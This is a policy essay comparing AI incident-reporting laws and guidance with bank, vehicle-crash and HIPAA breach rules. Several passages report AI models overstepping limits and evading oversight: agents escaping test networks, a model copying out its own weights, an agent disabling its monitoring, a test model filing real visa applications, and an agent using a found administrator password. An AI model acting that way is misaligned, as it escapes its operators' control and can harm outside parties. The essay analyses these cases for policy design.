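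A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the emergency office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents. It doesn't cover a developer that learns thieves are about to use its stolen model in an attack if the thieves haven't injured anybody yet. The rule mainly helps when one person has been hurt and others are still in danger, or when a deceptive model poses an immediate threat.

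The deadline also depends on what counts as "discovering" an incident. SB 53's reporting section has no equivalent of HIPAA's reasonable-diligence test, so a developer that investigates slowly can more easily argue that its 15 days have not begun.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was much broader before it was amended. The earlier version, on the New York State Senate website, counted any event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" as a safety incident. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists examples such as a model acting without a user's request, or unauthorised access to its weights. A developer would have had to report the theft of a model even if the thief had done nothing with it.

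The amended Act replaced this with California's approach. The New York State Senate text of the amendment requires death or bodily injury before stolen weights or loss of control must be reported, as SB 53 does. But New York kept a shorter deadline. Developers have 72 hours to report to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

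The 72 hours start when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the law. So a developer can't postpone the deadline by refusing to reach a conclusion. Suppose police tell a developer on Wednesday that they have probably traced an injury to a stolen copy of its model, and the developer's own staff confirm this two weeks later. In New York the deadline would probably fall on Saturday, but in California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when its staff confirmed it, and that its 15 days began then.

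But in New York, the developer must reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has already happened. A developer that reasonably believes its stolen model will hurt someone next month has nothing to report under the stolen-weights clause. New York lowered the amount of proof that triggers a report, but the proof must still show the same harm.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as New York's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says it closely tracks the other two states' definitions and thresholds. Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury,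 according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*. Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a vendor's summary, says the 72 hours run from when the developer learns of the incident and gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### The EU's separate questions of harm and cause

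The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident also requires harm, but its reporting rule separates the question of whether somebody has suffered serious harm from the question of whether the AI system caused it. American state laws tend to combine the two.

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires providers to report an incident only if harm has occurred, but they don't need proof that their system caused it. Under Article 73, a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, "or the reasonable likelihood of such a link". If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects that the system was a cause. Suppose a hospital's triage software gives a patient low priority and the patient dies. If the provider thinks there is a 30% chance that the ranking contributed, it probably has to report. If the same software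 wrongly ranks 200 patients and nurses catch every mistake, the provider doesn't have to report the near miss.

Defenders of harm-first rules can argue that the EU AI Act deals reasonably with uncertainty about what caused a harm. A provider will often know within hours that a patient has died, while an investigation into the cause may take months. The Act doesn't let the provider wait for the investigation to end, but it allows an incomplete first report. After reporting, the provider must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. To limit double reporting, Article 73 requires some providers that already have equivalent duties under other EU laws to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

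The deadlines are still somewhat circular. The usual 15-day limit starts when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the serious incident. But an event counts as a serious incident only if the AI system directly or indirectly led to the harm. A provider that knows about a death but does not know its software was involved can say that it was not yet aware of a serious incident.

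The word "indirectly" matters because someone usually acts between an AI system's output and the injury. The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 includes harm that results from a person's decision, such as when a doctor relies on a faulty analysis of a scan and gives the wrong treatment. Under the draft, the provider can't avoid reporting by blaming the doctor, though the final wording may differ. The Act called for the guidance by 2 August 2025, but consultation on the draft ran until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026.

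The definition is also less clear than the case for harm-first rules suggests. DLA Piper (2025) describes many of its terms as undefined or vague and reports broad criticism from industry. People can usually agree on whether someone died, but they may argue for months over whether damage to property was "serious" or whether a biased hiring system infringed a fundamental right. Disputes like these leave it unclear whether an incident must be reported.

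### Which EU duties now apply

In July 2026, the EU published the final Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

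The effect on Article 73 is less clear. The postponement covers three sections of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, has a general start date of 2 August 2026, and the list of exceptions in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* does not include Article 73. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* adds that duties not specifically addressed by the amendments keep their original dates. Formally, then, the reporting duty has applied since August. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A provider could reasonably argue that it has no duty to report until December 2027.

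Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2025 to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. These providers must track serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. The AI Office will also receive the Article 73 reports about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

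A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets more definite deadlines for reporting under Article 55. Companies that sign it have two days to report infrastructure disruption, ten for deaths and fifteen for other serious harm, the same as providers of high-risk systems. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out. In each case, a reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report.

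The five-day rule makes the code quite different from the American state laws. If a thief copies a frontier model and nobody is hurt, a signatory should tell the AI Office within five days, but SB 53's provision on stolen weights doesn't require it to tell California. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so a company that hasn't signed the code could dispute having to report one. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

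### Why bank regulators removed "potential" harm

American bank regulators had to decide whether banks should report potential harm or only actual harm, and they explained their choice in the Federal Register. In late 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation proposed that banks notify them of serious computer incidents within 36 hours. Their basic definition of an incident, taken from a federal standards body, covered events that caused actual or potential harm to a computer system or its data, as well as actual or imminent violations of security policies.

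Banks and trade groups objected that the proposed rule was too broad and would lead to reports of minor events. In the final rule, *Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), the agencies removed the word "potential" and the part about security policies, so that the rule would focus on incidents most likely to have a material effect on banks.

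The agencies also narrowed two other phrases. The proposal covered incidents that "could" seriously disrupt a bank. Commenters considered this speculative, and the final rule covers incidents that have seriously disrupted a bank or are "reasonably likely" to. Under the proposal, the 36 hours started when a bank believed "in good faith" that such an incident had occurred. The agencies accepted that this was too subjective, and the 36 hours now start when the bank "determines" that one has occurred.

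The bank rule therefore supports harm-first reporting less than the removal of "potential" suggests. It requires actual harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. If criminals encrypt a bank's main computer, that harm has occurred before any customer loses money. The bank must then report if serious disruption is reasonably likely, even if it has not yet happened. The harm required is closer to what the previous section called compromise than to the death or bodily injury in SB 53.

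Bank regulators can also rely on a narrower reporting duty because they examine banks regularly and can ask about incidents that fell below the threshold. California's emergency office has no comparable staff inside AI companies.

The rules differ at least as much in what starts the deadline as in its length.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the critical safety incident |
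| RAISE Act | 72 hours | Determining that one occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief |
| SB 315 | 72 hours | Learning of the incident |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Usually 15 days at most | Becoming aware of the serious incident, with an earlier report once a causal link is reasonably likely |
| US bank rule | 36 hours | Determining that a qualifying incident occurred |

A short deadline that starts with the company's own determination can be less demanding than a longer one that starts earlier. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes a similar Securities and Exchange Commission rule, which gives public companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after they determine that it is material to investors. This protects companies from having to publish guesses, but it also gives them a reason to delay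 that decision. New York's "reasonable belief" wording deals with that problem while keeping the harm requirement, and is probably the best drafting among the three state laws.

### Whether the duty starts too late

The main objection is that a report can't prevent a harm that has already happened. Merken and Scarcella note that a company that discovers alarming AI behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule. The company's engineers could know about the danger for months before any outsider hears of it.

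Defenders reply that a report of one harm can still prevent the next. If a hospital in Lyon reports a death linked to faulty scanning software, regulators can warn every other hospital that uses it. The Commission describes early detection of risks as one of the aims of Article 73, which is fair for products like this. The reply works well when harms are fairly small and likely to recur, but badly for the disasters that SB 53 was mainly written to prevent, because the first one may kill more than 50 people.

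Supporters of requiring proof of harm first can also point out that incident reports are only one source of information. Under SB 53, large developers must publish their safety frameworks, assess the catastrophic risks of models they use internally, and send the emergency office a summary of those assessments every three months. The law also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. All 50 states already require companies to notify people about breaches of certain personal data, so an AI law doesn't need to repeat that duty.

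These are real advantages, but a regulator cannot rely on any of them to learn about a recent incident. A developer can propose a reasonable alternative schedule for its summaries, and it chooses what to emphasise in them. The employee protections help only if someone is willing to come forward. The Legislature also removed contractors from those protections, so they do not cover an outside tester who notices the danger first.

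SB 53's deception provision is a better reply to the objection. A developer must report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt, as long as the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A legislature can therefore require harm in general but make exceptions for specific warning signs it considers serious enough to report early. This seems a sensible compromise, though legislators would have to know the right warning signs in advance. It also concedes part of the objection, because the exceptions would be unnecessary if waiting for harm were always good enough.

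Finally, defenders argue that a legislature can start with a narrow duty and widen it as evidence accumulates. A spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Starting in 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updates each year to the law's definitions of frontier models and developers. Its review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the Legislature would have to amend that definition without a recommendation. The emergency office must also publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but companies don't have to send it incidents that fall outside the definition. Legislators who want to know whether the threshold is too high will have to learn about those incidents from voluntary disclosures, outside researchers or the press.

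## The case for reporting the event whatever its result

If developers have to report only incidents that cause harm, the regulator learns of harmless ones only by chance. An event-based rule requires a report whether or not harm follows. If an AI agent gets out of its test environment, for example, the developer must report the escape, and neither the developer nor the regulator has to prove anything about its effects.

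Supporters of this approach think that other developers need to know how the safeguard failed, and that they can often learn little about this from the damage. Suppose an agent leaves a test network through a badly configured gateway and starts probing an outside server. Whether this harms anyone depends on whose server it is, how well the owner has protected it and how soon somebody notices, and the developer controls almost none of these things. The gateway has the same fault and needs the same repair whether or not anyone is harmed.

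Failures also tend to outnumber harms, so they give earlier warning. Suppose an industry has five developers, each with four such escapes a year, and each escape has a 2% chance of hurting someone. The chance that none of the twenty hurts anyone is 0.98^20, or about 67%. Under a harm-first rule, the regulator would probably receive no reports all year, and each developer would know only about its own four escapes. An event-based rule would give the regulator twenty reports to compare.

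Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues similarly that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, while an accident shows what failed once. Aviation is the usual precedent. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report close calls in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. Aircraft operators must also notify accident investigators of certain events, such as a fire in flight, even if everyone lands safely.

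The argument assumes that harmless and harmful failures have similar causes. If most escapes come from careless configuration, but a catastrophe would come from a model that hides its plans, then even a thousand reports of configuration mistakes won't do much to prevent the catastrophe.

### The federal definition of a control incident

The clearest official version of the idea is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the federal standards body (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published in October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

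It defines a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those limits can be explicit or implicit, but they must be meant to define the task or maintain human oversight. The actions "may or may not affect an external party", so an agent that switches off its own monitoring inside a sealed test environment could cause a control incident without affecting anything outside it.

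Hoefer recounts that one of Anthropic's test models filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real form on a department website and submitted that instead. The department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised. A reporting rule based on harm or compromised data would therefore have little basis for covering the incident, even though the model had plainly left the task its operator gave it.

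The guidance defines a near miss at an earlier stage than most discussions of incident reporting do. A control near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one. An agent that tries a locked exit may have caused a near miss. If it gets through and finds nothing on the other side, it has caused a full incident, which a definition based only on injuries would also class as a near miss.

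The agencies also separate control incidents, which originate with an AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or its information. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine it was told to leave alone may cause a control incident without a break-in.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. A footnote therefore counts actions caused by a prompt injection as instructed, and excludes them as the primary cause of a control incident. This exclusion suits researchers studying what agents do unprompted, but makes the definition a poor basis for a general reporting law.

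All ten of the guidance's practices are voluntary, including notifying the government. Hoefer describes channels for sharing both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The White House's new AI task force, however, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It has put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

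### Proposals for a legal duty

A month before the guidance came out, the think tank GovAI recommended mandatory reporting of near misses. Its paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by Zaheed Kara, also recommends covering incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Kara points out that the public learned of the recent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, from researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved. Since several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, this suggests the laws were missing important events.

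Including training and testing matters because harm-first laws are weakest at those stages. A model used only by its developer has few chances to injure the public, but the developer may learn more from its misbehaviour than from anything customers report. Kara also recommends independent investigations of serious near misses and a trial of legal protection for candid reports.

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers it covers, based on the risk they could pose to national security or public safety. A covered developer would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that one of the following had occurred.

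| Subject | What the developer must report | Does it have to judge the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Signs that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access | No |
| Model weights | Theft or unauthorised access, a credible attempt at theft, or a model apparently trying to copy its weights out | Only whether an attempted theft was credible |
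| Cyberattacks | Capabilities that could materially help attacks on important software or infrastructure | Yes |
| AI research | Evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up AI development | Yes |
| Weapons | Capabilities that could help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | Yes |
| Lucky escapes | Any of the above that was reasonably likely and would have posed a serious risk, but that only luck prevented | Yes |

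Only the first two rows come close to an event-based rule. The rows on cyberattacks, research and weapons mostly concern what a model could do, so a developer might have to report a test result even though nothing has gone wrong. The developer would also have to decide whether the capability could pose a serious risk, which is much the same judgement event-based rules are supposed to avoid.

The control row has an exception for tests. A developer need not report behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, as long as the model is not in production use and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do there. Without such an exception, a laboratory that designs tests to make its models cheat would have to report the cheating it set out to provoke.

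The clause on lucky escapes is narrower than the federal definition of a near miss. It applies only if something other than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm. Suppose a model gives a student working instructions for a dangerous weapon, and the student only wanted to see whether it would answer. Only the student's good intentions prevented harm, so the developer might have to report the event. If a filter had blocked the answer, the clause would not apply. This excludes many routine events, but also cases where only the last of several safeguards worked, which other developers might want to know about.

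The Secretary would have to require faster reports of imminent or continuing risks of serious harm. Developers would add to their first reports as they learned more. The Secretary would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about such risks and 30 days to tell them about any other report. The maximum penalty would be $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation.

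The bill has not moved far. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on the day Moran introduced it, and lists no amendments. Moran had hoped a separate reporting bill would move faster than the broad AI legislation then under discussion, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026).

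A broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed anyway. Representative Jay Obernolte sponsors it, and its text dates from 22 July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, the bill has a 72-hour deadline and four triggers for a critical safety incident, three of which require no harm. Both federal bills therefore differ from the state laws, which mostly require reporting only after death or injury.

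### Crash reports for automated vehicles

American road safety regulators already require some companies to report incidents regardless of cause. In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued a reporting order to 108 companies, as Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) describes. The current version is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025.

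The order applies to a crash on a public road if the driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The duty to report therefore still applies if the system handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. A failed attempt to switch the system on also counts. A crash can be reportable even when the system did nothing wrong, for example when a van runs into the back of an automated car waiting at a red light and someone goes to hospital.

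How soon the company must report depends on the result of the crash and the kind of system.

| Result of the crash | System that can do all the driving, at least in some conditions | System that assists a driver who must stay attentive |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | 5 days | No report |
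| Other property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where the automated vehicle was alone or struck something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, where another vehicle struck it | No report | No report |

The order is only partly event-based, since a crash must involve at least some damage, injury or death. If a car brakes just in time to miss a cyclist, the company has nothing to report. The order does remove the argument about cause, which California's loss-of-control clause and the EU's rule both keep.

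The order also covers crashes that the company has not confirmed. A company has notice of a crash once it receives facts or allegations that meet the definition, "regardless of whether the manufacturer has verified those facts". A newspaper story or a lawsuit can be enough. An event-based rule must still assign the burden of proving whether the event happened, and NHTSA has put nearly all of it on the company. Moran's bill is less strict, because a developer has to report only if it at least reasonably believes that the event happened.

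NHTSA's older early-warning regulations are closer to a harm-first rule. They require a manufacturer to report a death only if somebody has alleged a defect, and the reports arrive quarterly. In its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, NHTSA explains that these reports do not identify which vehicles had automated systems and come too late for it to follow up some crashes. The agency was asking permission to keep collecting data, so it had reason to stress the data's value, but its complaint is convincing. A family whose relative has just died in a crash may not know that an automated system was engaged, let alone that it was defective.

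The reports do not show that automated driving is dangerous. If drivers use a system for 40% of their miles and it is switched on during 40% of their crashes, NHTSA cannot infer from those figures whether the system was at fault. The agency has to look for patterns, such as several similar crashes involving the same software, and then investigate them.

### What NHTSA cut in 2025

NHTSA kept the order's 30-second test and reduced the reporting around it. Early in the second Trump administration, some had speculated that the agency would repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

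Companies previously had one day to report the most serious crashes and ten days to update those reports. NHTSA extended the first deadline to five days because the old one forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's own follow-up often did not begin for several days. The one-day deadline also added little because companies tended to contact the agency directly about the most noteworthy crashes.

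NHTSA stopped requiring monthly reports from companies that had nothing to report. It dropped the least serious crashes of fully automated vehicles, along with driver-assistance crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed. It also let one company report on behalf of several, because duplicate reports had been of little use to investigators and sometimes caused confusion. The agency estimates that the yearly reporting burden fell about 39%, from 31,319 hours to 19,208.

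NHTSA openly aimed to ease the burden on industry. Its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said the changes would let manufacturers "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). But the agency could also use four years of reports to decide which ones were useful. This is a good argument against starting with a narrow duty and widening it later, because a regulator can't judge the usefulness of reports it never received.

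### Judgement about the event

The main objection to the federal definition is that deciding what counts as "significant" or "uninstructed" requires the judgement that an event-based rule was meant to remove. Suppose an operator tells an agent to finish a stalled data transfer by any available means, and the agent uses an administrator's password it found in an old file. The operator never mentioned the password, so the action seems uninstructed under the guidance's wording, but a developer that didn't want to report it could argue that "any available means" covered it.

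The agencies seem aware of the difficulty. They advise developers to state the limits of each task clearly and to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses. They list severity scoring as an area for future work. For now, two laboratories could both follow the guidance and still classify the same behaviour differently.

Even in its own press release about the guidance, the NSA (2026) described control incidents differently, writing that they involve "significant actions with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent". The agent that disables its monitoring in a sealed test might not meet that description. A legislature that copied the press release rather than the guidance would bring back part of the harm test, perhaps without meaning to.

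Triggers that are more mechanical also need interpretation. NHTSA revised its definition of "engaged" in 2023 (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). On its crash-data page, NHTSA says that companies have sometimes reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, and vice versa.

The objection is correct that reporting still requires judgement, but a developer can usually decide from its own instructions and the record of what the agent did, without evidence from outsiders about harm. A regulator can check the decision against the same record and rewrite a definition that companies keep misreading.

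A developer could also make most of the judgement in advance. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case", a set of claims about why a system is safe enough, before releasing the system to the public. Any event that weakens one of those claims is then an incident, which the developer must report to the government within 24 hours. If the developer claims that an agent cannot reach the internet without permission, one unauthorised connection is an incident, whatever the agent did online. But developers would have a reason to write vague claims, so somebody outside the company would have to review them first.

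### Trivial events and unnoticed ones

A listed event can also be trivial. The federal guidance tells developers to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities", so a law that listed every such action could require a great many reports. Apollo Research, which published the national security proposal, compares this to the problem a company's security team faces in defining an incident. A narrow definition misses attacks, a wide one creates unnecessary work, and a complicated one wastes staff time on deciding whether it applies.

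NHTSA's two deadlines suggest a partial solution. Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 agent tests a day, and one in a thousand involves a small breach of the rules. That would produce about 300 reports a month. The laboratory could list them all in one monthly file and report only the serious breaches within days, so seriousness would determine how soon the regulator hears of an event. Someone would still have to sort the 300, but a serious breach mistaken for a minor one would still reach the regulator later, in the monthly file.

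Events that nobody notices are a harder problem. Under the presume-harm rule, good logs can help a company show that an event was harmless and avoid reporting it. An event-based rule offers no such reward, because the company must report even harmless events, and better monitoring reveals more of them. NHTSA can partly ignore this problem because crashes are conspicuous, and a driver, an insurer or the police will often tell the manufacturer. An AI agent, however, could leave a test network for an hour and return without anyone noticing.

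Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of AI escapes may have occurred over the summer of 2026. Chris Painter, the president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress that companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests. A law that requires developers to report incidents whatever their result would therefore also need to require monitoring. Otherwise, the developers that monitored their agents least would report the fewest incidents.

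## What happened to HIPAA reports when the burden moved

If presuming compromise makes organisations report more, HIPAA reports should have increased after HHS changed its rule in 2013. The change is an imperfect natural experiment. The same kinds of hospitals and insurers reported to the same government office before and after it, but HHS also lowered the reporting threshold when it clarified the burden of proof, so the lower threshold alone could explain an increase.

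The change should have increased reports of small breaches more than large ones, because small breaches had been easier to waive. A hospital that lost an unencrypted laptop holding 5,000 Social Security numbers would almost certainly have had to notify under either test. A hospital that mailed one patient's appointment record to another could have argued before 2013 that nobody faced a significant risk of harm, but this was much harder to argue afterwards.

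### The counts from 2009 to 2024

HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA, reports the number of breaches to Congress. It counts breaches that affect 500 or more people as large. A dash in the table marks a missing figure.

| Year | Large breaches | People affected by large breaches | Small breaches | People affected by small breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (from 23 September) | 45 | 2.4 million | 5,521 | 12,000 |
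| 2010 | 207 | 5.4 million | Over 25,000 | Over 50,000 |
| 2011 | 236 | 11.4 million | 25,705 | 151,605 |
| 2012 | 222 | 3.3 million | 21,194 | 165,135 |
| 2013 | 262 | – | – | – |
| 2014 | 285 | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 265 | 113.3 million | – | – |
| 2016 | 327 | 16.6 million | – | – |
| 2017 (to 21 December) | 335 | 4.9 million | – | – |
| 2018 | 302 | Over 12 million | 63,098 | Nearly 297,000 |
| 2019 | 408 | – | 62,771 | – |
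| 2020 | 656 | Over 37 million | 66,509 | – |
| 2021 | 609 | 37.2 million | 63,571 | 319,215 |
| 2022 | 626 | 41.7 million | 63,966 | 257,105 |
| 2023 | 732 | 113.2 million | 68,315 | 269,290 |
| 2024 | 663 | 242.9 million | 74,299 | 340,618 |

The first two rows come from the 2009–2010 edition of HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, and most of the recent rows come from the 2023 and 2024 editions. Thomson Reuters' *HHS Reports to Congress on HIPAA Compliance and Breach Notifications* gives the totals for 2018. The large breaches for 2013 to 2015 are from *Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*, a brief on the government site HealthIT.gov. The counts for 2016 and 2017 are from *Analysis of 2017 Health Data Breaches* (Gross 2018), which used HHS's public list. That list gives slightly different totals from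 the reports to Congress.

The 2011 and 2012 figures for small breaches come from Watterson, Greene and Williams (2014), *New HIPAA Reports to Congress Shed Light on OCR Enforcement*, and those for large breaches come from National Law Review's *Health and Human Services (HHS) Issues HITECH Act Reports to Congress*. Bricker's *HHS sends two new HIPAA reports for 2011-2012 to Congress* mislabels the numbers of people affected in those years, 151,605 and 165,135, as numbers of small breaches. A reader who took them for breaches would conclude that reports of small breaches had fallen by more than half after the rule changed.

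Counts for 2024 also differ between sources. HHS received 742 reports of large breaches that year, but some were about earlier incidents, and only 663 of the breaches occurred or ended in 2024. Large breaches fell 9% from 2023 when counted by date of occurrence, but hardly changed when counted by date of receipt, since HHS had received 746 reports in 2023.

The number of people affected is a poor measure of how well the rule works, because one incident can account for most of it. About 192 million of the 242.9 million people in the 2024 figure, or 79%, were affected by a single ransomware attack on the claims processor Change Healthcare.

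### When the increase came

Reports of small breaches showed no upward trend before the change. The last 100 days of 2009 produced 5,521 reports, a rate of about 20,000 a year, and the annual totals then stayed between 21,000 and 26,000. By 2018 the total was 63,098, almost three times as many as in 2012. It grew by 18% over the next six years.

Two counts by the news organisation ProPublica help date the increase. In February 2015, KPBS (2015) published ProPublica's finding that organisations had reported more than 120,000 small breaches since October 2009. Truthdig's *Small-Scale Violations of Medical Privacy Often Cause the Most Harm* gives a total of over 181,000 by that December. About 77,400 of these were from 2009 to 2012, which leaves roughly 104,000 for the next three years.

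The December total should include nearly all the small breaches from 2013 and 2014 but only some from 2015, because organisations had until the following March to submit the 2015 ones. The average was about 52,000 a year over 2013 and 2014 if the total included none from 2015, or about 35,000 a year over all three years if it included all of them. Either figure is well above the total for any year under the old test.

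The total also grew by about 61,000 between February and December 2015. The deadline for reporting small breaches from 2014 was 1 March 2015, so many of these reports were probably about breaches from that year. It was the first full year under the new test, which organisations had to follow from 23 September 2013. However, the totals are journalists' rounded figures, and HHS's inspector general found that the office did not log small breaches in its tracking system. The totals are good enough to place most of the increase before 2016, but not to measure it year by year.

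Large breaches followed a different course, rising from 222 in 2012 to 265 in 2015 and only 302 in 2018. They then more than doubled in two years, long after the rule had changed.

This partly settles the lawyers' 2013 disagreement. The National Law Review, which predicted more notifications, seems to have been right about small breaches, while Kirk Nahra, who expected little difference, was closer to right about large ones.

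### What a small breach looks like

The 63,966 small breaches in 2022 affected 257,105 people, an average of about four each. The typical small breach affects fewer people than that. If 99 hospitals each send one patient's letter to the wrong address and another hospital loses a file on 300 patients, the average is also about four. HHS found that most small breaches in 2009 and 2010 affected one person. HIPAA Guide's *Medicaid Data Breach Report for 2016 Published by OIG* describes a later inspector general study in which about two thirds of 1,260 breaches at Medicaid agencies and their contractors affected one person.

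Most of these incidents are mundane. In 2024, 94% of small breaches involved unauthorised access or disclosure, and in 60% the data was mainly on paper. Staff faxed records to the wrong person, attached files to the wrong patient or looked up a colleague's treatment. A hospital can rarely prove that such a disclosure did no harm, but it often knows exactly whose record went where, so it can notify the patient cheaply and without a long investigation.

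The new rule may have added reports of small incidents. In 2012, the average report affected 7.8 people. In 2022, there were 42,772 more reports than in 2012 and 91,970 more people affected, or only about two people for each additional report. This would be expected if organisations had started to report misdirected letters they used to waive. But the average was also about two in 2010, under the old test, so it clearly changes for other reasons as well.

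Small breaches accounted for 99% of all reports in 2024 but only 0.14% of the people affected. Reports of small breaches may still be more than paperwork, because these breaches can do serious harm. Another ProPublica investigation, published in December 2015 (KPBS, 2015), found that violations affecting one or two people often do the most harm, while the damage from mass breaches had been "mostly hypothetical". A thief with 80 million records may never use a particular patient's, but a relative or colleague who looks up one patient usually has a reason for wanting to know.

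### Electronic records and ransomware

The spread of electronic records does not seem to explain the increase. More people can open an electronic file than a paper one, and the software keeps a log that may expose a nosy employee. But if this had caused the increase, the share of small breaches on paper should have fallen. Watterson and colleagues put it at 61% in 2012, almost the same as in 2024. The number of small paper breaches therefore rose from roughly 13,000 to 44,304 while healthcare was moving away from paper.

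Electronic records may still have contributed to the increase. In 2024 organisations reported 15,209 small breaches in electronic medical records, and a fault in an electronic address list can send paper letters to the wrong homes. Even without those 15,209 breaches, the 2024 total would be about 59,000, nearly three times the 2012 total.

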